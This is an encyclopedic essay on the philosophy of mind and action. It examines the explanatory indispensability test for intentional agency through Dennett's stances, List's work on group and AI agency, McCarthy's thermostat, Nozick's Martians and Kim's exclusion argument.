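# The explanatory indispensability test for intentional agency

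## What the test says and why anyone wants it

The explanatory indispensability test is a criterion in the philosophy of mind and action for identifying intentional agents, which are systems that act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. A system counts as a real agent when nobody can adequately explain its behaviour without treating it as one. The idea grew out of the work of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who from 1971 onwards examined how people predict a thing's behaviour by asking what it believes and wants. Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, later gave the idea a realist form, in which the need for such an explanation is evidence of a capacity that the system has independently of any observer. Philosophers apply the test to humans, other animals, companies, states and AI systems.

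A taxi ride illustrates the test. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, imagines a passenger who asks one driver for Victoria Station one day and another driver for King's Cross the next, and who reaches the right station both times. A purely physical account of what the two events have in common would describe the neural processes in two brains, the movements of two bodies and the mechanics of two cars, and at that level of detail the rides share very little. A shorter account, in terms of agents, is that each driver understood where the passenger wanted to go, had a reason to drive there, and formed the intention to do so. This account also covers rides that nobody has observed yet. For example, if roadworks close the usual street, the driver will probably take another one.

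So the drivers pass the test, though List hedges. He calls the physical explanation extremely hard, and "perhaps impossible, in practice", which is weaker than saying that none exists.

### Agents, beliefs and desires

The test requires beliefs and desires only in a functional sense. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a target state to bring about or a ranking of several such states. The ranking can also be written as utilities, which are numbers that are higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. These definitions identify a state by its role in producing behaviour and leave open what, if anything, it feels like.

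List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says that an intentional agent meets at least three conditions. It has states that represent how things are, it has states that represent how it would like things to be, and it can act on its environment to further its goals in light of its beliefs. His example is a man who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. Neither the belief nor the desire explains the walk on its own, since someone who wanted tea just as much but thought the kitchen had run out would go to the shop.

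The test sets a low bar for agency. It does not require emotions, language, moral reasoning or consciousness, although human agents have all of them. List leaves out consciousness deliberately, because he prefers thin definitions that do not build in contested assumptions. He acknowledges that on some philosophical views agency does require consciousness, and a reader who holds one of those views will think the test requires too little.

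Beliefs can't be observed directly, so someone who accepts the definition still needs a method for finding out which systems satisfy it, and Dennett's stances provide that method.

### The three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) introduced the stances with the example of a person playing against a chess computer who wants to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would start from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, and trace the effects through the circuits to a move. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be "a pointless and herculean labor". From the design stance, the player ignores the hardware and assumes the machine will work as designed, which here means following the program's instructions. From the intentional stance, the player works out the most rational move for something that has the goal of winning, is bound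 by the rules of chess and is informed about the board, and expects the machine to make that move.

Each move away from physics makes prediction easier but adds an assumption that may turn out false. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine breaks down. An intentional prediction fails then too, and also if the program is not very good at chess, since the human player has assumed that it will find the best move. Dennett called intentional predictions precarious, but he thought they were the only manageable ones for the best chess programs of 1971, which had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

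The stances are just as familiar away from computers. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, notes that a cook who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner is using the physical stance. Almost anyone can use the design stance to tell when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, but predicting what the clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium takes the physical stance. The intentional stance works roughly as follows. An observer treats the object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. An observer with no theory of mouse brains can thus predict that a mouse that sees a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another will go for the cheese.

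Anyone can take any stance towards anything, a difficulty Dennett himself raised using the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. If it were rational, it would then stay put, as it does. But everyone already knew it would, so attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. If a test required only that an agent-level description fit, every piece of furniture would count as an agent. That is one reason to require instead that an explainer need the description.

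### How a physical system can need more than physics

Taxi drivers and mice are entirely physical systems. Defenders of the test use the notions of supervenience and multiple realisation to answer the suspicion that talk of such systems' beliefs can only loosely summarise what their particles are doing, and that facts about the particles explain everything.

One level supervenes on another when there can be no difference at the higher level without some difference at the lower level. Two bodies of gas whose molecules are in exactly the same state cannot differ in temperature. The reverse does not hold, because many different arrangements of molecules have the same mean kinetic energy and therefore the same temperature. This is an example of multiple realisation, in which many different lower-level states can underlie the same higher-level state. Alongside temperature, List gives the example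 of wanting chocolate and believing that there is some in the kitchen, a state that quite different configurations of neurons could plausibly realise.

Let S be the set of a system's possible micro-states (complete descriptions at the lower level) and M the set of its macro-states. Supervenience means that there is a function f from S to M, so each micro-state determines the macro-state. Multiple realisation means that f is many-to-one, so a macro-state m can correspond to a whole class of micro-states, all those s for which f(s) = m. In real systems this class may be infinitely large, and List adds that it may be infeasible to describe what its members have in common using micro-level terms alone. The two taxi rides were an example. Everything that happened in both cars was physical, but there was no usable way to say in physical terms why the rides belong together.

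List also compares agency with unemployment, which exists even though it does not appear in quantum mechanics. The comparison shows that agency's absence from fundamental physics is a bad argument against it. It gives less support to the claim that agency is real, since the influence of star signs does not appear in quantum mechanics either. The evidence for beliefs and desires is that predictions based on them come true. Dennett draws this contrast in *True Believers*. He says that if astrological predictions worked for some people, we could call those people "astrological systems", but as far as anyone knows there are none.

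### What speaks for having such a test

The test doesn't require any hidden ingredient. People who doubt that a machine could be an agent often think that it is only a mechanism. Dennett replies, in a 2003 passage that List quotes, that human beings are also "made of mindless robots and nothing else", by which he means their cells. If mechanical parts ruled out agency, they would rule it out for people too. In a blog post about free will, which he takes to include agency, List likewise insists that there is "no further mysterious ingredient" to look for once the stated conditions hold.

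A second attraction is that the test applies whatever a system is made of. Dennett noted in 1971 that people treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of what the machines consist of, where they came from, or whether they are conscious. List describes three kinds of hardware for agency: biological in animals, electronic in robots and other AI systems, and social in organisations, where members and their procedures play the role that neurons or circuits play elsewhere. This neutrality is partly an assumption, because it follows from defining belief and desire by their function. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can support a belief will reject those definitions before applying the test.

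Because the test does not depend on what a candidate is made of, one standard can cover people, animals, organisations and machines, and candidates in any of these groups can fail it. Economists model firms as rational pursuers of profit, and scholars of international relations model states as strategic players, so firms and states are plausible candidates. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street at this moment are not, because ascribing a goal to them as a group would not improve any explanation. In List's view, a thermostat also fails, because a mechanical account explains its behaviour at least as well as saying that it "believes" the room is too cold, and is by some standards simpler.

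The test also lets people compare explanations instead of disputing the inner nature of agency, and much of that comparison is scientific work. List describes the claim that some organisations need an agent-level explanation as partly empirical and partly methodological. So the test's verdicts are provisional. List concedes that he could no longer uphold his conclusion about humans if a future science explained human behaviour better without beliefs and intentions.

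### From Dennett to List

Dennett's first version of the test, in a 1971 paper, was modest. There, whether something counts as an intentional system depends on the strategy an observer uses to explain and predict it, and the definition "does not say that Intentional systems really have beliefs and desires". Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he made the stronger claim that any system the intentional stance predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He held that although observers are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, whether it succeeds is an objective fact. This later version is the main source of the constitutive reading of the test, on which to be an agent is to be explicable from the intentional stance.

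List and Philip Pettit worked in the opposite direction in their book *Group Agency* (2011). According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they first set out functional conditions for agency and then argued that companies, trade unions, churches and universities can meet them. They also appealed to explanation. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List says the book holds that good social science often requires ascribing intentional states to groups as well as to individuals.

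*Why Free Will Is Real* (2019) applied the argument to individual human beings. In it, List presents agency and choice as higher-level phenomena, comparable to an ecosystem or an economy. According to a review by the philosopher Peter Graham (2020), List means by indispensability that intentional explanations are more parsimonious than any lower-level replacement and more counterfactually robust, meaning that they still hold when circumstances vary. Graham takes the claim to cover even potential future explanations. That is much stronger than "impossible, in practice", and it is in tension with the concession that new science might overturn the verdict.

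List first circulated his paper on AI in December 2024, and the August 2025 version is to appear in *Synthese*. In it, he applies the approach to artificial systems and states the indicative reading, on which needing the agent-level explanation is evidence of agency but not what agency consists in. He compares this to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but is not itself the ability to drive.

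In the same paper, List returns to the chess computer and reaches a different view from Dennett's. He thinks we can explain the machine's behaviour equally well without mentioning choices or goals, by describing it as a fixed rule that takes each position on the board to the next. He therefore does not count it as a choice-making agent, a status he reserves for systems where the agent-level view is clearly superior. But he also allows that a system may qualify if its complexity makes other explanations practically infeasible, and Dennett had said something close to that about the chess programs of 1971. Whether the machine passes the test seems to depend on whether a rule counts as a rival explanation if it exists but no opponent could use it during a game.

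### The steps in order

Taken apart, the test has four steps.

1. Someone gives an agent-level explanation of the behaviour, one that cites what the system believes, wants or intends. It has to do more than the story about the lectern did.
2. Someone sets beside it a lower-level explanation of the same behaviour, citing only parts or mechanisms: particles, neurons, algorithms or, for an organisation, its individual members. The choice of rival matters. Particle physics is a weak competitor in the taxi case, whereas a wiring diagram is a strong one for a thermostat.
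3. They compare the two. The measures that List names, when he weighs high-level against low-level causes in AI systems, are empirical adequacy, informativeness and parsimony. If the lower-level explanation does as well on its own, the system fails.
4. If no adequate explanation leaves the agent out, they infer that the system really is an agent. On the constitutive reading there is hardly anything left to infer. On the indicative reading this is a step from evidence to a conclusion, and a critic can grant everything before it and still maintain that talk of the system as an agent is a useful fiction.

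## How good an agent-level explanation has to be

The story about Dennett's lectern fitted the facts perfectly and was worthless as an explanation. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to say what an agent-level explanation must do beyond fitting the facts. There are four possible requirements, from weak to strong:

1. The description is possible. Someone can find beliefs and desires that would make the behaviour rational.
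2. It is useful for prediction. With its help, observers correctly expect behaviour that they would not otherwise have expected.
3. It is the best explanation. It accounts for the behaviour better than any available lower-level explanation.
4. It is indispensable. No adequate explanation of the behaviour leaves it out.

An agent-level explanation can be the best one available without being indispensable, because a mechanical explanation may be worse but still adequate. Moving from prediction to explanation sets a different requirement as well as a stronger one, because people can predict things they cannot explain.

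### A description that fits anything

The first requirement excludes nothing, because the lectern trick works with any object. Whatever an object does, an observer can credit it with the desire to do exactly that and the belief that nothing stands in its way. For example, an observer can say that a boulder rolls downhill because it wants to be in the valley, and if it gets stuck halfway, that its desire has changed.

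Dennett also objects that he had tailored the lectern's beliefs and desires to fit "in a quite unprincipled way". He thinks proper ascription follows principles. As a first approximation, an observer should attribute to a system belief in all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. The basic desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. A false belief needs a special history, such as hearing it from a clever friend who was honestly mistaken. With these principles, an observer can work out what a mouse believes about a cat before the mouse moves, but has no reason to credit a lectern with a belief about where the centre of civilisation is.

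The computer scientist John McCarthy excludes such cases in another way in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). If two ascriptions of belief account equally well for everything a machine does, and one includes only some of the beliefs in the other, McCarthy prefers the one with fewer beliefs. A stone or a lectern does nothing and never changes state, so an ascription with no beliefs accounts for it completely. This is a firmer reason to exclude the lectern than the story's lack of predictive power, which depends on what the observer already knows. A visitor who had never seen furniture might learn something from the story about the lectern, but under McCarthy's rule we would still ascribe no beliefs to it.

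### Useful for prediction

An agent-level explanation works better for lightning than for the lectern. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so the way to protect an underground water pump is to make another, better path more obvious to the lightning. Dennett similarly advises gardeners in places with late spring storms to plant apple varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". He also says that a clam that believes there is danger nearby will keep its shell shut until it is convinced the danger has passed.

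Dennett admits that such a collection mixes serious attributions with metaphors and "outright frauds". But he declines to separate real believers from things that people merely find convenient to treat as believers, because he thinks the sorting would either never end or end with an arbitrary decision. He points out that the strategy works a little even in the worst cases, which is enough to distinguish them from objects on which it never works.

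If an agent-level explanation only had to be useful, lightning would count as an agent, though a lectern would not. Dennett sets a higher standard: the intentional stance must predict a system's behaviour "reliably and voluminously". He does not say how many predictions are enough, but his examples differ enormously in how many they allow. Treating lightning as an agent predicts only the path of a discharge, and attributing beliefs to a clam predicts little more. The stance helps predict a chess computer's moves across a huge range of positions. Even when it does not single out one move, it usually narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

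The stance lets us predict much more about people. Dennett imagines that the US Secretary of State announces that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like this has ever happened, yet anyone can predict that the President will confer with the Cabinet and relieve him of his duties, that there will be a news conference, and that people will write editorials and then letters about the editorials. Dennett thinks we could not predict these events using any practical extension of physics or biology.

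Usefulness also varies from one observer to another. Someone with little mechanical aptitude may find it handy to think about what a thermostat believes, whereas an engineer who understands the device has no use for the idea. Dennett agrees that it would be intolerable for something to be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one, and he answers by appealing to the objective success of the stance. That success shows that the predictions come true, but not that anyone needed the stance to make them. Dennett takes this worry to its limit by imagining Martians who can predict people from physics alone.

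### Prediction without explanation

List does not like alcoholic drinks and chooses a non-alcoholic one whenever he goes to a restaurant. Friends who know his preferences can predict this. A waiter who had only tallied his past orders could predict it just as well but couldn't explain his choices. If the menu were unfamiliar, the friends would still have a good idea of what List would avoid, but the waiter wouldn't.

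Dennett draws a similar distinction using astrology. If astrological forecasts did work for some people, astrologers could teach us how to make them, but we would still want to know why they worked, and the astrologers might have no idea. He also asks why the intentional strategy works. It works on a thermostat because engineers designed the device well. This answer is true but uninformative, though anyone can easily find out how the mechanism works. The strategy works on people because evolution designed them to believe and want roughly what they ought to. This is just as uninformative, but Dennett had no better answer, because in 1981 nobody knew how the machinery in the brain did it.

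List's test is about explanation, so predictive success alone cannot satisfy it. He passes over this difference quickly in the August 2025 version of his paper, where he quotes a later definition of Dennett's, on which an intentional system is anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, and then restates it as the view that an agent is something people can explain well from that stance. The waiter's tally shows that prediction does not guarantee explanation. People can also explain actions they could not have predicted. Dennett concedes that the intentional strategy cannot predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, but once the trader has sold, a fear of rising interest rates may explain the sale well.

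An explanation adds an account of what the behaviour depends on. List looks for difference-making causes, factors whose presence brings about the effect and whose absence would have prevented it, other things equal. In his example, a committee member's intention to vote "yes" is a difference-making cause of their raised arm. They would not have raised it without the intention, and they still would have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances.

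This helps separate lightning from the chess computer. A programmer can change a chess program's goal from winning to losing without changing its information about the rules and the board, and the program will make different moves. Nobody can change lightning's desire in the same way, because saying that it "wants" the best way to ground only restates the fact that a discharge tends to take the easier path.

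### The thermostat and the chess computer

The thermostat is a harder case because the agent-level description fits it so well. McCarthy considers one that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes to it the goal that the room should be OK and three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. It has no beliefs about other subjects, such as the weather or the battle of Waterloo. The three beliefs arise from observation, are consistent, and lead to action that serves the goal.

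The agent-level explanation isn't wrong, but it is no better than the mechanical one, so the thermostat fails the third requirement.

McCarthy agrees that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to thermostats to study them, but he defends doing so. He argues that different thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and that the belief structure is more constant across the class than the mechanisms are. This multiple realisation counts against an explanation that cites a particular mechanism, but not against a design-stance explanation, because "it turns the heat on when the room is too far below the setting" is also true of the whole class.

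McCarthy had a more practical case in his own house, where it was once too hot upstairs. Either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. Neither was mistaken. The downstairs controller had "tried" to turn off the flow of hot water but "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. Talk of beliefs and attempts was a convenient way to list the possible faults, though a plumber could equally well have described them as two faulty sensors and a stuck valve.

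List rejects the chess computer too, but the fixed rule he substitutes for choices is much harder to state than the thermostat's. Let A(x) be the set of legal moves in position x, and let V(x, a) be the program's rating of move a in that position. On the agent-level description, the computer chooses the move in A(x) with the highest V. List's alternative is a function T, where T(x) is the position that results from that move. One could define T by pairing every position with its successor, which is infeasible for chess, or by using V. List concedes in a footnote that a definition that needs V may not have eliminated the choice-theoretic format.

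A third option is to cite the chess computer's code. The code rates the legal moves and picks the best one, and it is debatable whether this is a lower-level rival to the agent-level explanation or the same explanation in another notation. The thermostat doesn't raise this problem, because its complete rule fits in one sentence. The case for an agent-level explanation is therefore stronger for the chess computer, even if List is right that neither device strictly needs one.

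### Enriching the thermostat

Dennett thinks even a few simple beliefs are too much to attribute to the thermostat, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With different attachments, the same control box could regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train. An observer can properly ascribe to the box only the belief that "the A is too F" or "too G", and that to make the A more F it should do K. What the letters stand for depends on what the box is connected to.

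Dennett then imagines adding connections. He gives the device an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition rules out some of the things that A, F and K could have stood for, since a box that looks for shivering people and orders heating fuel would be useless for controlling a train.

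Many interpretations of a simple thermostat's internal states are consistent with its working properly. Each connection added to the device is another condition that an interpretation has to satisfy, so fewer interpretations fit, until in practice (though never in principle) only one is left. At that point Dennett is willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. He credits McCarthy with an analogy from cryptography, in which two unrelated solutions may fit a very short coded message but are less likely to fit a longer one.

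The enriched device would also adapt if someone moved it to a new environment, because its sensors would register the difference and put it into a new state that suited the new conditions. A simple thermostat attached to a water tank would carry on exactly as before.

Dennett's argument concerns what the device's states are about. He does not offer it as a comparison of explanations, but it affects how the mechanical and agent-level explanations compare. He notes that general-purpose vision alone would require vast complications inside the device, so a mechanical account of why it ordered fuel would have to cover image processing, inference and a search of dealers' prices. The agent-level account is still only that the device believed the cold would last and wanted the room to be warm.

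Complexity alone would not make a system an agent. McCarthy observes that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them. List remarks that an AI system may qualify as an agent if its complexity makes non-intentional explanations practically infeasible, but the agent-level explanation must also be good in its own right. Nobody can calculate every eddy in a river, but beliefs and desires don't explain the eddies, so the river is no closer to being an agent.

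Dennett sees "no magic moment" in the transition from a simple thermostat to a system that really represents the world, only a progression through fancier thermostats and household robots to people. If he is right, getting a yes-or-no verdict from the test requires drawing a line on a continuum. List partly accepts this, since he allows that agency can be richer or narrower and that judgments of free will may come in degrees.

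### McCarthy's comments on Dennett

McCarthy thought that Dennett had set the standard too high. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), which he wrote before Dennett's paper was published, he suggests that Dennett demands unnecessarily complete sets of intentional states to convince behaviourists, who distrust talk of inner states, that the strategy is worthwhile. McCarthy compares this to starting the number system with 2 to persuade sceptics that numbers make sense. He places the thermostat at level 1 or perhaps 2, as a trivial case that is still part of the series.

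He doubts that ascribing beliefs always requires ascribing goals. Elsewhere he imagines a trip-planning program that may have to treat books as having a passive kind of knowledge, although a book has no goals. List could accept this and still deny that the book is an agent, because he requires an agent to act and to have desires as well as beliefs.

McCarthy also suggests that the intentional stance may be an example of the design stance, since intentional systems have to be the way they are to achieve their goals with the information and computing power they have. If so, the two accounts of the thermostat are more like two descriptions of one design than rival explanations.

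His main point is about the kind of concept that belief is. A Socratic questioner demands a definition that settles whether something has a belief in any conceivable state of the world. McCarthy replies that intentional concepts are meaningful only in approximate theories, and that anyone who pushes them beyond the limits of those theories has to improvise. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* contains a sketch of how this works. A detailed theory T describes the world by a state s, and an approximate theory T′ describes it by a state s′. Let atp(s, T′) mean that T′ is applicable when the world is in state s, and let corr(s, s′) mean that s′ corresponds to s. McCarthy then requires that

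∀s (atp(s, T′) → ∃s′ corr(s, s′)),

so that wherever T′ is applicable, some state of T′ corresponds to the detailed state. But T′ may also contain quantities that correspond to nothing in T. People can sometimes construct a counterpart in T, but its definition will often seem arbitrary.

In McCarthy's example, two ski instructors disagree about why a pupil fell. One thinks he would not have fallen if he had bent his knees, and the other blames the way he distributed his weight. They watch a film and agree that the first instructor was right. The question has a definite answer within their shared theory of skiing, which lets one thing vary while the rest stays fixed, so they did not have to imagine a whole alternative world. McCarthy applies the same analysis to the claim that a machine would have acted differently if its intentions had been different.

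We can use the theory of beliefs and desires to answer many "what if" questions about people, a few about thermostats and almost none about lightning. On this view, there may be no further fact about whether lightning really wants anything.

Indispensability also looks like the wrong thing to demand. McCarthy calls ascribing mental qualities to a machine legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. But he says it is "perhaps never logically required even for humans". He lists reasons to ascribe beliefs to a program even when its complete listing is available. People may be unable to observe its current state directly, a simulation may be a billion times too slow, and no finite number of simulations may yield the general statements people want. By his account,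 these reasons all come from limits on what people can know and work out. Anyone who thinks there is a deeper reason why humans need to be explained at the agent level has to say what that reason is.

### From "indispensable" to "good explanatory reasons"

List has weakened his requirement too. In the first draft of his paper on AI, archived online on 5 December 2024, he asks whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as an intentional agent with alternative possibilities and control over its actions. In the March and August 2025 versions, he asks whether we have "good explanatory reasons" to do so. He also changed his claims about simple optimisers, such as the chess computer, and about complex AI systems.

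| Version | Main question | What simple optimisers lack | When a complex AI system could qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Is the agent-level view "explanatorily indispensable"? | An indispensable agent-level view | Its complexity rules out non-intentional explanations |
| March 2025 | Are there "good explanatory reasons" for it? | A superior agent-level view | Its complexity makes them practically infeasible |
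| August 2025 | Are there "good explanatory reasons" for it? | A clearly superior agent-level view | Its complexity makes them practically infeasible |

In all three versions, List keeps the stronger word for humans, saying that ascribing choice-making agency to them is often indispensable. In the last version, he adds that a good intentional explanation is evidence of agency, "especially" if the intentional stance is explanatorily necessary.

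The new wording appeared in March 2025, along with the comparison between evidence of agency and a driving licence, and the two changes are consistent. List points out that successful explanations that assume gravity are evidence that gravity exists. Physicists did not first have to prove that every possible theory needs it. If agent-level explanations are likewise evidence of agency, a good one should provide some support for it even when other explanations are available.

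The weaker requirement is also much easier to check. Showing that a description is indispensable means ruling out every adequate explanation that omits it, including those nobody has thought of yet, whereas researchers can show that there are good reasons for it by comparing the explanations they already have. Under the weaker requirement, an animal or an AI system can therefore remain a candidate for intentional agency while scientists make progress on its mechanisms.

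But "good explanatory reasons" excludes very little. McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program whose code is available are good by any normal standard, and they apply to a lot of ordinary software. There can also be good reasons for both an agent-level and a mechanical explanation of the same device. List excludes the thermostat only by adding that the agent-level view must be "clearly superior". In effect, his 2025 test requires the agent-level explanation to be the best by a clear margin, but he doesn't say how large.

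The weaker wording also makes it harder to conclude that the system really is an agent. Under the stronger wording, no adequate explanation can leave the agent out, so a critic who thinks agency is a useful fiction has to say why we can't explain the system without it. The weaker wording requires only good reasons for the agent-level explanation, and the critic can accept all of them while pointing to an adequate explanation without an agent.

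## Whether a complete physical account would make the agent dispensable

The most thorough explanation without an agent would be a complete physical one, covering every particle in a person's body and surroundings. Nobody has such an account, but the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked what would follow if somebody did. In his objection, which Dennett reports in *True Believers*, beings arrive from Mars who are so intelligent that humans are to them as simple thermostats are to clever engineers. They see Wall Street as swarms of subatomic particles rather than as brokers, bids and sell orders. Yet they can predict days in advance what ink marks will appear on the paper tape that records the closing Dow Jones average, without ever using the intentional stance or even the design stance.

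If the Martians can explain humans without attributing beliefs and desires to them, then humans seem to be believers only to observers with limited minds. Whether the agent-level explanation is indispensable would then depend on the observer, which Dennett calls intolerable.

### Dennett's reply

Dennett thinks the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker telephone in an order for 500 General Motors shares. They can predict precisely how his fingers will move on the dial and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But indefinitely many other motions, even those of other people, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see this, they have "failed to see a real pattern in the world they are observing". He compares them to someone who has studied an engine without realising that different devices would work as its spark plugs.

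The Martians could work out what would have happened if the broker had used another finger, or if a colleague had made the call, and they would be right every time. But they lack a reason to group these cases together. The calls have little in common physically, so the Martians would need the concept of an order for 500 shares to state the generalisation.

This is a good argument for higher-level descriptions, but not yet for agency in particular. "Spark plug" is a higher-level description too, and spark plugs have no beliefs. A programmer could group the calls as inputs that the exchange registers as an order, without mentioning what anyone wants. Dennett gets closer to agency when he adds that, at some points in social life, what people do depends on whether they believe or want a certain thing, and not on their other similarities or differences. For example, traders who learn that a company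 is about to announce a loss tend to sell its shares, whether they heard the news by telephone or read it in a newspaper. To state that regularity, the Martians would have to mention what the traders believe.

Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and they hear her say that the caller is coming home early with the boss, then ask the caller to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction but has to calculate an enormous number of interactions, including how the car slows at an intersection five miles away and so avoids hitting another vehicle. The Martian can't understand how the Earthling made the prediction after hearing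 only one side of the call.

A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford pointed out that a Martian who included the Earthling in its calculations would not be surprised, because it would have predicted the Earthling's prediction too. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled by how a mechanism so cut off from the relevant events could produce a true sentence about them. The Martian's own calculations would spell out the Earthling's prediction word by word, as if on a Ouija board, without explaining why it was true.

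The contest shows that the regularity does not depend on the observer's limitations. The car arrives whoever is watching, and someone who knows the regularity can predict its arrival from very little data. But the Martian also predicts the arrival correctly, and its prediction is safer because it would have foreseen a collision. So the agent-level explanation needs far less data and computation than the physical one, but a being with unlimited resources has no need to reduce either.

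Dennett notices a flaw in his own story. By competing with the Earthling, the Martian already treats it as something with beliefs and a desire to win. He could repair the story by having the Earthling learn Martian and wear a disguise, but he thinks the flaw shows that beings who observe, theorise, predict and communicate must view themselves as intentional systems. They might fail to recognise humans as intentional systems, but they can't lack the concepts.

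This makes it unlikely that any intelligent being could give up the intentional stance altogether, but it does not show that the Martians need the stance to explain us. Dennett says that whether the stance is unavoidable depends on one's interests. On his view, a Martian can take the physical stance towards anyone, itself included, but also needs the intentional stance for purposes such as learning what others know. The Martians could therefore regard one another as agents and humans as complicated thermostats. To show that this would be a mistake, Dennett has to return to the patterns on Wall Street and argue that humans display the same kind of pattern that the Martians find in themselves.

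### In principle, in practice, and for a given question

Nozick's objection and Dennett's reply can both be right, because "dispensable" can mean different things:

- **In practice:** explainers can do without the agent-level description given the data, time and computing power they actually have.
- **In principle:** a being with unlimited data and computing power could do without it.
- **For a given question:** at least one adequate answer to that question leaves it out.

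In principle, the Martians could predict any single movement without the agent-level description, and Dennett accepts this. He calls it a dogma of the physical sciences that the physical stance will always work in principle, setting aside quantum mechanics. In practice, nobody can explain most human behaviour without the agent-level description. The remaining dispute is whether even the Martians would need it to answer some questions.

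Whether a physical account is enough depends on what we ask about the broker. Nerves and muscles are enough to explain why his finger pressed a key with a certain force. But when we ask why he bought General Motors instead of Ford, we want to know what would have led him to buy Ford. List, drawing on research into how people explain things, notes that "why" questions usually have this contrastive form. A record of every particle's actual path does not answer them because it leaves out what would have happened on other paths. The Martians could calculate those other paths, but they would still have to decide which changes were worth reporting.

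For some questions, the physical account is better. Dennett points out that nobody can draw the normal wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier, and that people also suffer fatigue, malfunctions and design flaws. When someone is deceiving himself, there may be no fact about exactly what he believes, and ascribing more beliefs to him may not help explain his behavior.

The result of the test depends heavily on what "dispensable" means. If an agent-level explanation has to be indispensable in principle for predicting movements, humans fail, because we can conceive of the Martians, who predict movements without one. If it only has to be indispensable in practice, whether something counts as an agent depends on the explainers' equipment. The test works better if the explanation has to be indispensable for answering particular questions, but its defenders then have to say which questions count.

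### What the two taxi rides have in common

List's question about what the two taxi rides have in common is of this sort. A complete physical account would give the Martians a very long explanation of each ride, but it would not show what the rides have in common.

List concludes that, in general, supervenience does not imply explanatory reducibility. The physical facts fix each driver's intention, but that does not mean anyone can explain the intention in physical terms. Supervenience guarantees only that some function f assigns a macro-state to each micro-state. Reducing the explanation also requires a way to state, in physical terms, which micro-states f assigns to "intends to drive the passenger where he asked to go".

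The Martians could try to list those micro-states for every possible driver, car and route. The list might be infinite, and they would need a rule for what to include. The obvious rule is to include any state in which the driver has the intention, but that uses the agent-level description they were trying to avoid.

A defender of the physical account can reply that the Martians might survey an infinite list, or might find a physical description of the whole class that humans would never think of. List does not rule this out. He says only that such a description might be infeasible, and his argument shows that supervenience alone gives us no reason to expect one. The disagreement depends mainly on whether a complete list would count as an explanation. Someone who thinks it would can agree with List about every physical fact and still think the drivers' intentions are dispensable.

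List also shows that a system can be deterministic at the micro-level but not at the macro-level. Suppose two micro-states, s₁ and s₂, both realise the macro-state m. The laws of physics always take s₁ to t₁ and s₂ to t₂, and t₁ and t₂ realise different macro-states, n₁ and n₂. A system in macro-state m may then go on to either n₁ or n₂. List understands an agent's options in a similar way. A taxi driver can have two possible routes at the agent level even if the physical facts already determine which one he will take.

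Critics object that the openness only reflects our ignorance of the micro-state. List replies that determinism is always relative to a level of description, so the critics are merely repeating that the lower level is deterministic. Even if he is right, the Martians have an advantage, because they know which route the driver will take. We need the agent-level description to say what the driver's options are and why one appeals to him, but it may not be enough to predict his choice.

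### The exclusion argument

Even if nobody can replace an agent-level explanation, the states it cites might not cause anything. The taxi driver's intention could be a convenient label for a class of brain states that do all the work. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim pressed this worry in what is now the standard argument against treating mental states as causes in their own right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, Norman Malcolm introduced the modern version of its main principle in 1968, and Kim developed it most fully. The argument runs as follows:

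1. Suppose that a person's intention I causes an action A, such as raising an arm.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. So A has one, and it is plausibly the neural state N that realises I.
3. I supervenes on N but is not identical to it, because other neural states could have realised the same intention.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause, it has no other cause at the same time, unless two independent causes happen to converge on it.
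5. I and N are not independent, because N determines I.
6. Therefore I does not cause A, which contradicts the supposition.

The exception in step 4 covers cases such as someone dropping a lit match into the rubbish just as lightning strikes the house, where either would have burned it down without the other. An intention and its neural realiser aren't independent causes like these, since the intention is present because the realiser is. The main support for step 2 is that conservation laws seem to rule out non-physical causes, and that neuroscience has succeeded in tracing behaviour to brain processes.

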